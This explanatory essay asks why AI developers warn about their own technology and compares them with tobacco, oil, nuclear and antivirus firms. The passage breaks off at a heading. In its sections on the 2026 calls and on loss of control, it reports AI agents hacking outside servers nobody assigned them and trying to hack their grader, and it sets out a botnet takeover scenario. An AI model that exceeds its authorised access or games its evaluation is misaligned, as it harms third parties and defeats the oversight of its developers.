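# Why AI developers build a technology they call dangerous, and how earlier industries differed

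## What does it mean that AI developers warn about their own product?

An AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, the heads of several of these companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and some have named human extinction as a possible outcome. Their companies have kept building it. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP news report in The Star, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks by June 2026. Both had also filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing.

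Many people outside the industry find it hard to understand why AI developers warn about their own product. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column said in September 2026 that when Americans are told tomorrow's AI could become vastly more powerful, the obvious response is to ask why the companies are racing to build it. How odd the behaviour is depends on what one expects from a company that sells something risky.

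### Who speaks about a risky technology

Arguments about a risky technology usually involve three kinds of speaker. The maker is the company or group that creates and sells the technology. Makers normally gain by reassuring people, because customers keep buying, investors stay, and legislators turn to other matters. An admission of danger can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit years later. Makers tend to know the product best because they see the test results first, but they also have the most to lose from sharing bad ones.

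Security vendors, such as antivirus companies, sell protection against attacks on technology, usually technology that somebody else made. Customers will not pay for protection against a threat they do not believe in, so vendors benefit from alarming them. People in computing use the term FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) for alarming claims that a company makes to sell a product or harm a rival.

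Outside critics and regulators sell neither the technology nor the remedy, but they also have interests. Campaigners need attention and donations, academics have reputations to protect, and legislators want votes. A regulator gains powers and budget when the public takes a danger seriously, and takes the blame if it approves something that later kills people. Outsiders also have less information than the maker.

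People discount claims that serve the speaker's interest, such as a carmaker's praise of its own brakes or a burglar-alarm salesman's account of local crime, though these claims may be true. A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to speak against its interest, and people ordinarily give that kind of testimony extra weight. The testimony deserves that weight only if the warning hurts the company, and some listeners doubt that it does. In September 2026, US Vice President JD Vance said that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and compared the situation to a Trojan horse, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

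### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Human extinction is the clearest example of an existential risk, a term that also covers any equally permanent disaster.

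Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. So did many of the people who had done the technical work, including Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, two co-founders of xAI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer. University scientists signed the same sentence, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in computer science. The industry was not unanimous, since leaders from Meta had not signed, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) described the executives who signed as being in an "unusual position".

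The sentence is deliberately short, which let people sign who agreed on little else. The organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared that concern. The sentence contains no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would come about and no request for companies to do anything differently, so signatories could go on to train larger models without breaking a promise. Amodei did not favour slowing down at the time. He later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

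### The calls of September 2026

In that essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based this worry on the pace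 of recent progress and didn't attach odds to it.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that, after the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones.

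Altman was already moving in the same direction. In an interview the day before, he said that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable and that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on safety (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, *Fortune*). After the essay came out, he posted that he agreed with it. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Two days later, Altman published a longer post, which Kanchwala quotes at length in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Altman described two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong: humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or a single person, company or country could gain too much power through it. He welcomed federal safety rules but said that companies need not wait for them. He added that OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit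 argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run it expected to raise a model's capabilities significantly. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, contrasted this with the industry's older safety policies, which dealt mostly with releasing finished models and hardly at all with developing them.

Both men used the word "pacing" and explained that it did not mean halting. Altman said that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, a definition that allows many different speeds. Their position had not changed by the end of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman linked the case for building AI more closely to the case for restraint.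 In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), they gave one belief, that AI should empower people and leave them in control, as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes.

These statements are more informative than the 2023 sentence. They describe a mechanism, a rough timescale and a policy, and outsiders can check some of this, such as whether the evaluators get their access. The danger Amodei gave a date for, a captured internet, is also much less severe than extinction. The summary "AI companies warn about AI" leaves out how much the content of the warning has changed.

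### Four kinds of danger

Much of the confusion comes from the word "dangerous", which people apply to at least four different things.

A defective product can hurt someone by failing at the job the customer bought it for. A car's brakes might give out, or a chatbot might state the wrong dose of a medicine with no caveat. The maker is the natural one to blame for such failures.

In cases of misuse, the product works well, but the customer has bad intentions. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance, and research that could have led to biological weapons. A year earlier, it had reported that hackers, very likely a group backed by the Chinese state, had used its AI to target about 30 companies and government agencies. Both cases appear in ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated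 Press explainer.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. The usual explanation is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In 1951, before there was an AI industry, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from humans. In July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests, which makes the episodes weaker evidence about models in ordinary use. The episodes were also brief and did little harm. But as in the feared scenario, capable systems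 went after targets nobody had given them.

Wider social harm can come from the spread of AI or from who owns it, even if nothing malfunctions and no criminal misuses it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, lists job losses, expanded surveillance and growing concentrations of power, and argues that these are happening now. Executives raise this kind of danger too. Amodei counts economic disruption among the serious risks, and in January 2026 he named AI companies themselves as a risk, given their data centres, their expertise and their daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He called this "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say, in a passage carried by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Executives who warn of such dangers can also be accused of adding to them. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the venture capitalist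 Chamath Palihapitiya replied that the plan would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic's hands.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry, and a company has some choice about how to classify an event. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "significant security incident", the kind of language used for a defect that engineers will fix. Amodei interpreted the same intrusion as misalignment that would have been catastrophic in a stronger system.

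A company can therefore warn of one kind of danger and deny another without contradicting itself. Its chief executive may tell a legislature that future models could escape human control while its lawyers tell a court that the chatbot now on sale did not injure the plaintiff. Admitting a defect can cost the company far more than warning about a future loss of control, because a person injured by a defect can sue, while a future loss of control has no victims yet. When Amodei introduced the risks of AI in his September essay, he named loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, but not ordinary defects. The linguist Emily Bender objects to this kind of selection. In remarks that Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduces from a BBC article, she accuses the companies of pointing the public elsewhere while they damage the environment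 and exploit labour. This is a form of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

The phrase "their own product" is also imprecise. Most of the warnings concern models that are not yet on sale, or the direction of the whole industry. As the Axios columnists noted, the large developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them. They therefore often warn about progress that their audience cannot observe. But sometimes a warning concerns one finished model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had grown so much.

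### The contrast with earlier industries

Commentators often present AI developers' warnings about their own product as a break with history. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) says "unprecedented" would be a gross understatement for the fastest-growing companies in history warning that their products could destroy humanity. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that most 20th-century businesses answered evidence of harm by sowing doubt about it, as cigarette companies did from 1953. He calls AI companies' approach "radically different" because they flood the public with warnings about potential future risks.

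This historical claim could be wrong in several places. Kayser-Bril moves from "most businesses" to "all industries" within a few lines, and a handful of makers who warned early would disprove the stronger version. The people around the 2023 statement did not think they were doing something new. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, compared it to the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb, although those scientists worked for a government at war and had no product to sell. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also denies that the warnings are new, but on less flattering grounds. It treats the executives' talk of danger as a common narrative that already had a name in the 1970s.

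Cigarette companies denied that their product, used as intended, was killing the people who bought it, whereas AI developers warn mainly about misuse and about systems that do not exist yet. The fair comparison for the tobacco industry's denials is how AI developers respond when someone claims that a chatbot already on the market has done harm. A company's candour about the risk of extinction does not show that it will be candid about such claims.

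## What did the makers of earlier technologies say about their dangers?

A maker that reassures the public may simply be mistaken. Historians need its internal papers as well as its advertisements to show that it denied a danger it knew about. Lawsuits, whistleblowers and journalists have made such papers from tobacco and oil companies public. For nuclear power, much of the best evidence comes from congressional hearings in the 1950s, where companies described how bad an accident could be while asking for protection from the cost.

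### Tobacco and the call for more research

Scientists outside the tobacco industry were the first to find the danger of smoking. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, reported an association between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in *The Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed it in 1950, according to the scholarly review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024). In December 1953 the chief executives of the biggest US cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. The firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, because research could also produce doubt. They set up a research committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to TobaccoTactics'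 *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

On 4 January 1954, fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They placed it in more than 400 newspapers to reach an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*, a document in an archive of industry papers. They began by saying that recent experiments on mice had given wide publicity to a "theory" about smoking, although the papers of 1939 and 1950 had dealt with human patients. They told customers that cigarettes were safe, and pledged money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and a board of advisers with no interest in the cigarette business (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954).

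These claims are inconsistent. If the evidence was too weak to show that cigarettes caused cancer, it was also too weak to show that they were harmless, and the companies had stated their conclusion before the promised research began. But a call for more research is hard to oppose. Studies take years, good ones raise new questions, and the company can keep selling in the meantime. According to TobaccoTactics, the resulting doubt discouraged smokers from quitting and protected the companies in court. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* calls the strategy "endless research, not action", and adds that the committee offered scientists lucrative employment.

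Internal documents later showed that the industry knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive, and that it tried to hide both facts. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* (2023) lists some of the methods, which included funding research that claimed tobacco did not cause cancer and building an international network of consultants to influence opinion on second-hand smoke. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025), a planning document prepared in 1989 for a large British tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary marketing agreements with governments did not work. The industry promoted them anyway, to head off binding rules and gain access to ministers. The research committee, under a new name, lasted until a 1998 legal settlement forced the industry to dissolve it.

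### ExxonMobil's accurate forecasts

The oil industry's private knowledge is easier to measure, because it included numerical forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared those forecasts with what later happened. They gathered 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers with company authors. Twelve of these contained a total of 16 usable temperature forecasts. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

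The study first compared the predicted rate of warming with the observed rate, in most cases from the year of the document to 2019. A good climate model can fail that test because of a bad guess about how much coal, oil and gas people would burn. The study therefore also compared warming with radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. It fitted a line to temperature against forcing and multiplied the slope by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. This gives the warming that a forecast implies for each doubling, whatever emissions turned out to be.

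A forecast passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero. Ten of the 16 forecasts passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some were high, middle and low versions of the same calculation, and counting each data set once leaves 12, of which ten passed the first test and nine the second. The study's headline figure for accurate forecasts ranges from 63 to 83% across both tests and both ways of counting.

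The company's scientists predicted an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, with a margin of 0.04°C. The average of 18 academic and government models was 0.19°C. The paper also gives the forecasts a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that is no better than assuming the temperature will not change scores zero. The 16 forecasts averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 to 75%, depending on the test. The independent models averaged 69%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, probably the most famous of the period, scored between 38 and 66% on the first test.

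The margins of error that Exxon's scientists gave at the time are better evidence of what the company knew than the accuracy of their forecasts, because a forecast can come true by luck even if the scientists had little reason to be confident in it. The earliest forecast, from 1977, predicted far too much warming. The margins averaged about 21% either way, compared with 16% for independent academics, and they ruled out the possibility that humans were causing no warming.

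The company's public affairs strategy was different. An internal memo of 1988 recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Supran and colleagues set several later public statements beside the company's own research:

| Subject | What company scientists had found | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of more carbon dioxide | A 1982 forecast implied 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million than at 450 | In 2015 chief executive Rex Tillerson said "we do not really know" how the effects of those two levels would differ |
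| A coming ice age | A 1977 briefing for Exxon's management committee foresaw a period hotter than any in at least 150,000 years | In 1997 Lee Raymond, a chief executive, said that some of "today's prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s |
| When human-caused warming would become detectable | Eleven documents from 1979 to 1985 gave a median date of 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 the company said that uncertainties still limited its ability to determine the human role |
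| How much carbon people could emit and stay within 2°C or a similar limit | Five studies from 1982 to 2005 gave a range that contains today's best estimates | The authors know of no warning to investors, customers or the public |

Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and support campaigns for institutions to sell their oil shares. They disclose this, and others can repeat their comparison using the archived documents and public temperature records. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the result the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claim that critics had falsely accused it.

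Exxon's scientists published five of the 12 documents in the peer-reviewed literature, and their conclusions matched those of university researchers, so the science was not a company secret, as the phrase "what Exxon knew" can suggest. The internal papers are damaging because they show that managers had received the same conclusions. Exxon marked the 1982 forecast as proprietary but circulated it widely among its management. Exxon's public statements of doubt could mislead voters and shareholders who had never read a climate paper, though they were unlikely to mislead climate scientists.

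### Nuclear power and the accident nobody could insure

Nuclear companies had to discuss disaster before they had much of a product to sell. In 1954 Congress opened the field to private firms under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency with the double task of promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The companies soon found that they could not buy enough insurance. Mazuzan and Walker, in the NRC's official history *Controlling the Atom*, follow the negotiations that came next. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the present US regulator.)

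Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1954 that liability for an accident was "bigger than any that business has ever had to face". He said the damage could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. C. G. Suits, General Electric's director of research, testified the following year that careful design could reduce the chance of a serious accident but not eliminate it. The chairman of the utility Commonwealth Edison considered the hazard extremely remote and asked why the public should not share the risk through the federal government.

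The nuclear industry said that an accident would almost certainly not happen, and that the companies could not pay for one if it did. These claims are compatible, but Congressman Chet Holifield noticed a change in tone. In 1955 he said that industrial groups had built up a "great propaganda drive" for private nuclear power and were now "suddenly becoming a little coy".

Insurance executives studied the AEC's records and concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely but would be more serious than anything then known in industry. They eventually offered a little over $60 million of cover for each plant, when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. The companies building reactors wanted the government to cover the rest, and they became more insistent. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison said the lack of insurance would not delay his company's reactor. By March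 1956 he was saying the company would build the reactor but not load the fuel. A year later McCune told the committee that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois if Congress did not pass a law in that session. In the Supreme Court's 1978 *Duke Power* decision, Chief Justice Burger described the industry's testimony as a "categorical unwillingness" to take part without a limit on liability.

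The public heard much less about doubts over particular reactors. A group led by the head of Detroit Edison planned to build a fast breeder, a new type of reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. In June 1955 the AEC's outside safety advisers warned that the group's safety assumptions had "not been established experimentally", and said they would need experimental evidence before they could recommend operating the reactor so close to a populated area. That November, a small experimental breeder in Idaho partly melted during a test. The AEC approved construction near Detroit in the summer of 1956. The group expected to settle the open questions before it applied to operate the plant, and this was a defensible way to develop a new machine. But the AEC treated its advisers' reports as internal documents and normally published only its final decision.

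When the Joint Committee considered the insurance bill, it asked for an estimate of the worst that could happen. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory produced one in March 1957, known by its file number, WASH-740. They assumed that a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts, about 30 miles from a major city, released half of its radioactive fission products into the air. Depending on the weather and the size of the particles, they estimated between zero and 3,400 deaths, up to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage. Nine months earlier, the AEC had given Congress a top figure of $900 million for a plant of similar size. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls the new estimates "disturbing".

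The probability was harder to estimate. Some experts refused to give a number, while others put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The scientists warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". The official abstract of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* omits this caution and reports only that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely".

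President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $60 million of damage from an accident, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. The act capped the companies' liability at that total of about $560 million, a twelfth of the worst case in WASH-740. The committee's staff director had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC had originally wanted no limit and argued that nobody could estimate the losses, but it accepted one to get a law passed. Holifield objected that the bill would let industry take undue risks with public safety. He found almost no support in the House, which struggled to keep enough members in the chamber for a vote.

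The law did what the industry wanted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with helping to encourage private investment. Over the years Congress moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the present limit at about $16.3 billion per accident, with $500 million from the plant's own insurance and up to $165.9 million from each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. Time magazine judged that WASH-740's figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

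### When makers deny a danger

Cigarette and oil companies were in similar circumstances when they denied that their products were dangerous. The harm was already happening or becoming measurable. Smokers were dying of lung cancer in 1953, and Exxon's scientists expected human-caused warming to be detectable by about 2000. The products were also very profitable and caused harm in ordinary use, so a company that accepted the evidence could not simply fix a fault and carry on. Admitting the danger would also have helped people who were suing the companies or trying to regulate them.

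Nuclear companies in the 1950s were in almost the opposite position. No privately owned power plant was running yet, so there were no victims and no profits to protect. When General Electric admitted that an accident could bankrupt any company in the country, it did not expose itself to a lawsuit, and the admission helped persuade Congress to limit what future victims could claim. The companies conceded how large the danger was but played down its probability, because nobody would buy a reactor they expected to fail.

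Three cases can't establish a rule, and these are not a fair sample. The tobacco and ExxonMobil cases are famous because damaging documents became public. A company that quietly admitted a problem and withdrew its product would leave historians no comparable scandal to study. Still, all three cases fit the simple explanation that makers deny dangers when admitting them would harm their interests.

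Most of those circumstances are missing for the catastrophes that AI executives warn about. The harm hasn't happened, so nobody can sue over it yet. AI developers do have a business to protect, but customers pay for today's models, and the gravest warnings concern later ones. A smoker who believed the evidence on lung cancer had a reason to stop buying cigarettes, but someone who believes that a model built in 2030 might escape human control need not stop using a chatbot in 2026. Regulation is a real prospect, but the executives invited it with their calls in September 2026.

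Companies have more reason to avoid admitting harm that a current product may already have done, because an admission could lose them a lawsuit. If the explanation above is right, AI developers can be expected to talk freely about future catastrophe but behave much more like the older industries when someone blames a current product for an injury.

Kayser-Bril's April 2026 AlgorithmWatch article gives an example of the second kind of behaviour. In a March 2026 trial, Meta and YouTube were accused of designing addictive systems, and their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. The trial concerned addictive design, not extinction, so it is little evidence of how developers discuss advanced AI. But YouTube belongs to Google, and the head of Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so one corporate group can evidently ask for more proof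 of a present harm while warning of a future one.

Kayser-Bril claims that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy, citing a sequence of events in which he thinks executives drew politicians' attention away from current harms. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed at documented problems such as discrimination. That March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

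The sequence is suggestive, but other explanations also fit. Language models improved dramatically between 2021 and 2023, which gave politicians another reason to think about larger risks, and many university scientists with no AI company to protect signed the same statement. He also goes too far when he writes that the nuclear industry always minimised either the risk or the size of a catastrophe. Its spokesmen did call an accident remote, but McCune told Congress that the damage could exceed the assets of any company in the business, and he did so to obtain a law that his employer, General Electric, wanted. That makes the nuclear industry of the 1950s a closer precedent for AI developers than the cigarette companies are. But General Electric wanted the government to take over most of the financial risk, while Amodei and Altman have called for rules on how companies test and develop their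 models.

Kayser-Bril cites no internal document from an AI company. He says the executives may have agreed on their strategy at a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. Critics of the cigarette companies also once had to infer motives from public conduct. The first research based on the tobacco industry's internal documents appeared in 1995, 41 years after the Frank Statement.

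## Why did security vendors stress threats that software makers played down?

Most of the people who warned about smoking or the climate worked in universities, hospitals and government. Software makers also faced warnings from security vendors, which were selling antivirus programs by 1989 and benefited when computer users were afraid.

### Who paid for a software flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for example to steal files or take over the machine. The damage falls mainly on the user, so the software maker has less reason to prevent it. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that such incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical difficulty does. People want the operating system that everybody else uses and that most programs run on, so one company tends to dominate a software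 market. A company that ships early with flaws can beat one that ships later without them. Anderson considered it "perfectly rational" to release a product early and get it right by version 3. Strict security would also have made work harder for outside programmers, whom a new operating system needed to attract.

Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, put the maker's position into a formula:

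cost to the maker = cost of the patch + λ × losses of the users

A patch is a small update that repairs the flaw. λ is the share of users' losses that the maker bears through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability. If a flaw costs users $100 million and λ is 0.02, the maker loses $2 million plus the cost of the patch. Licence agreements keep λ low by limiting liability. Secrecy lowers it further, because customers can't punish a company for a flaw they don't know about.

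Software makers lost market value when flaws in their products were disclosed. Telang and Wattal studied 146 such announcements, covering 18 listed companies over more than five years. The average company lost about 0.6% of its market value, or $0.86 billion, on the day of the announcement. The loss was 0.8 percentage points greater when no patch was ready. The dollar figure implies that the companies were worth well over $100 billion on average, so it is a poor guide to losses at small software firms. Share prices fell about equally whether the company reported the flaw itself or an outsider found it, so a maker did not reduce the loss by coming forward, and it avoided the loss entirely if nobody discovered the flaw.

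Customers could have changed this by paying more for secure software, but they couldn't tell which software was secure. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software maker that takes an extra year to make its product secure can't charge more for it, because customers can't distinguish it from a less secure one.

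Buyers had the same trouble with security products. A customer whose antivirus program found nothing all year could not tell whether it had worked or whether the threat had been small. Independent tests might have helped, but someone had to pay for them. Under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, the seller chooses and pays the evaluator, and Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the half a dozen or so disputed cases he worked on. In February 1992 John McAfee, who ran the antivirus company McAfee Associates, paid a security association to test his program and five others. His scored 100% and the others scored 44% to 88%, but the test left out his two biggest competitors, as Quittner reported in *Software Hard Sell* (1992).

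Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes Akerlof's model, arguing that sellers of security are as badly informed as buyers. If so, a vendor who exaggerates may believe the exaggeration. The post cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its own security measures equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The survey is evidence that buyers are badly informed, but both theories predict that, so it doesn't show whether sellers are too.

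### The Michelangelo virus

The Michelangelo virus spread on floppy disks and did nothing noticeable until someone started an infected PC on 6 March, Michelangelo's birthday. It then overwrote parts of the hard disk. Researchers first found it in New Zealand in early 1991. It became news the next January, after the computer maker Leading Edge turned out to have shipped up to 500 infected machines. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) is a dated record of the claims that followed. The table adds one estimate from Smith's *The Little Virus That Didn't*, an article in the American Journalism Review.

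| Date in 1992 | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | John McAfee, antivirus vendor | Five million computers infected worldwide |
| 21 February | Tori Case of Central Point Software, a competitor of McAfee | Up to five million at risk, 500,000 of them in the US |
| 2 March | McAfee, on the *Today* show | "Over a million" infected |
| 3 March | Klaus Brunnstein, Hamburg University | 15% of PCs in Germany, 25% in the US and 30% in Britain |
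| 4 March | Peter Tippett, chairman of the antivirus maker Certus | Users were more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard |
| Before 6 March | Charles Rutstein, researcher at a security association | No more than 10,000 infected worldwide |

McAfee told Smith that he had based his projection on a study of 600 sites, where the virus had infected 15% of the computers. The projection depended on those sites being typical. He also said he had given reporters a range, "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick", which was wide enough to fit almost any outcome. The Associated Press and Reuters sent only the upper figure around the world. When a USA Today reporter asked McAfee and Rutstein for a working sample of the virus, both refused, which was reasonable for safety but left the reporter with no way to check their claims.

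On 6 March the virus destroyed data on a few thousand computers, as far as reporters could establish. AT&T found two cases among about 250,000 PCs. Some early damage reports were wrong. One newspaper had attributed 2,400 infections to the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where only 400 machines had a virus of any kind. McAfee later estimated the total at 10,000 by assuming that the victims who telephoned him were 5% of it, which implies about 500 calls.

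Sales of antivirus software were far more impressive. A spokesman for Egghead, the largest discount software chain in the US, told Quittner that its antivirus sales had risen 3,000%. An executive at Norton reported a fivefold increase and said the company had not had enough stock. McAfee distributed his program mainly over electronic bulletin boards and through sales agents, so he could meet almost any demand. His company went public later that year and raised $42 million, according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*.

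McAfee denied that he had hyped the virus to make money. He said that reporters had called him, and that his staff had lost time giving free advice to people who never paid. His claim about free advice is plausible, since only about 10% of users paid for software distributed this way. But his company also licensed its programs to large corporations for thousands of dollars each, and his sales agent said customers could hardly get through by telephone. Martin Tibor, a data recovery consultant, admitted that he had called the media partly to attract business, and he gained one client.

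Self-interest doesn't explain all the forecasts. Brunnstein was an academic, and his percentages implied more infections than McAfee's five million. Tippett would have profited from a panic but tried to calm people down. Journalists had their own reasons to prefer the larger number, and many didn't mention in their reports that McAfee sold antivirus software.

### Did the scare protect anyone?

On 6 March, McAfee told the Associated Press that damage was low partly because so many people had taken precautions. California's computer information manager agreed that there would have been serious problems without the hype. This defence is hard to refute from the damage figures alone, because an effective warning prevents the damage that would have shown it was justified.

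Researchers at IBM had better evidence because they had been recording virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly at large companies. Their data showed before the scare that Michelangelo was not very common (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995, *Computer Viruses*). The researchers had estimated that about as many hard disks would fail on 6 March from ordinary hardware faults as from the virus. In the two weeks before that date, reports of viruses rose to a record level because people were looking for them. People found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo.

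These findings rule out the idea that precautions turned a catastrophe into a minor nuisance. If five million machines had been infected and only 10,000 lost data, users would have had to clean 99.8% of the infected machines within weeks, and Michelangelo would have dominated the reports. But the searches also removed other viruses. White and colleagues thought that companies with antivirus software would have found these viruses within weeks anyway, while some other users might have stayed infected for a very long time. They still judged the hysteria "clearly out of proportion to the risk". IBM developed antivirus technology too, so this judgment came from inside the industry.

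Per Hellqvist of the antivirus company Symantec made a broader case for publicity in 2009, writing in *Why is security (still) a Utopia?* that he hated FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) but that it had "served a purpose". In his account, people installed patches and left suspicious attachments unopened when newspapers carried frightening stories about viruses every day. Interest faded when attackers began hiding their programs so well that users no longer noticed them. Hellqvist relies on experience rather than measurements, and his employer gained from the headlines. His explanation is still believable, and the rush to scan for the Michelangelo virus is an example of the effect he describes.

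False alarms also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. The British antivirus company Dr Solomon's estimated that the Michelangelo virus damaged 5,000 to 10,000 machines, in a history reproduced in Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo*. It concluded that the lost credibility of people who gave sensible advice outweighed any gain in awareness. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, so that conclusion is a judgement.

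### Figures that nobody can trace

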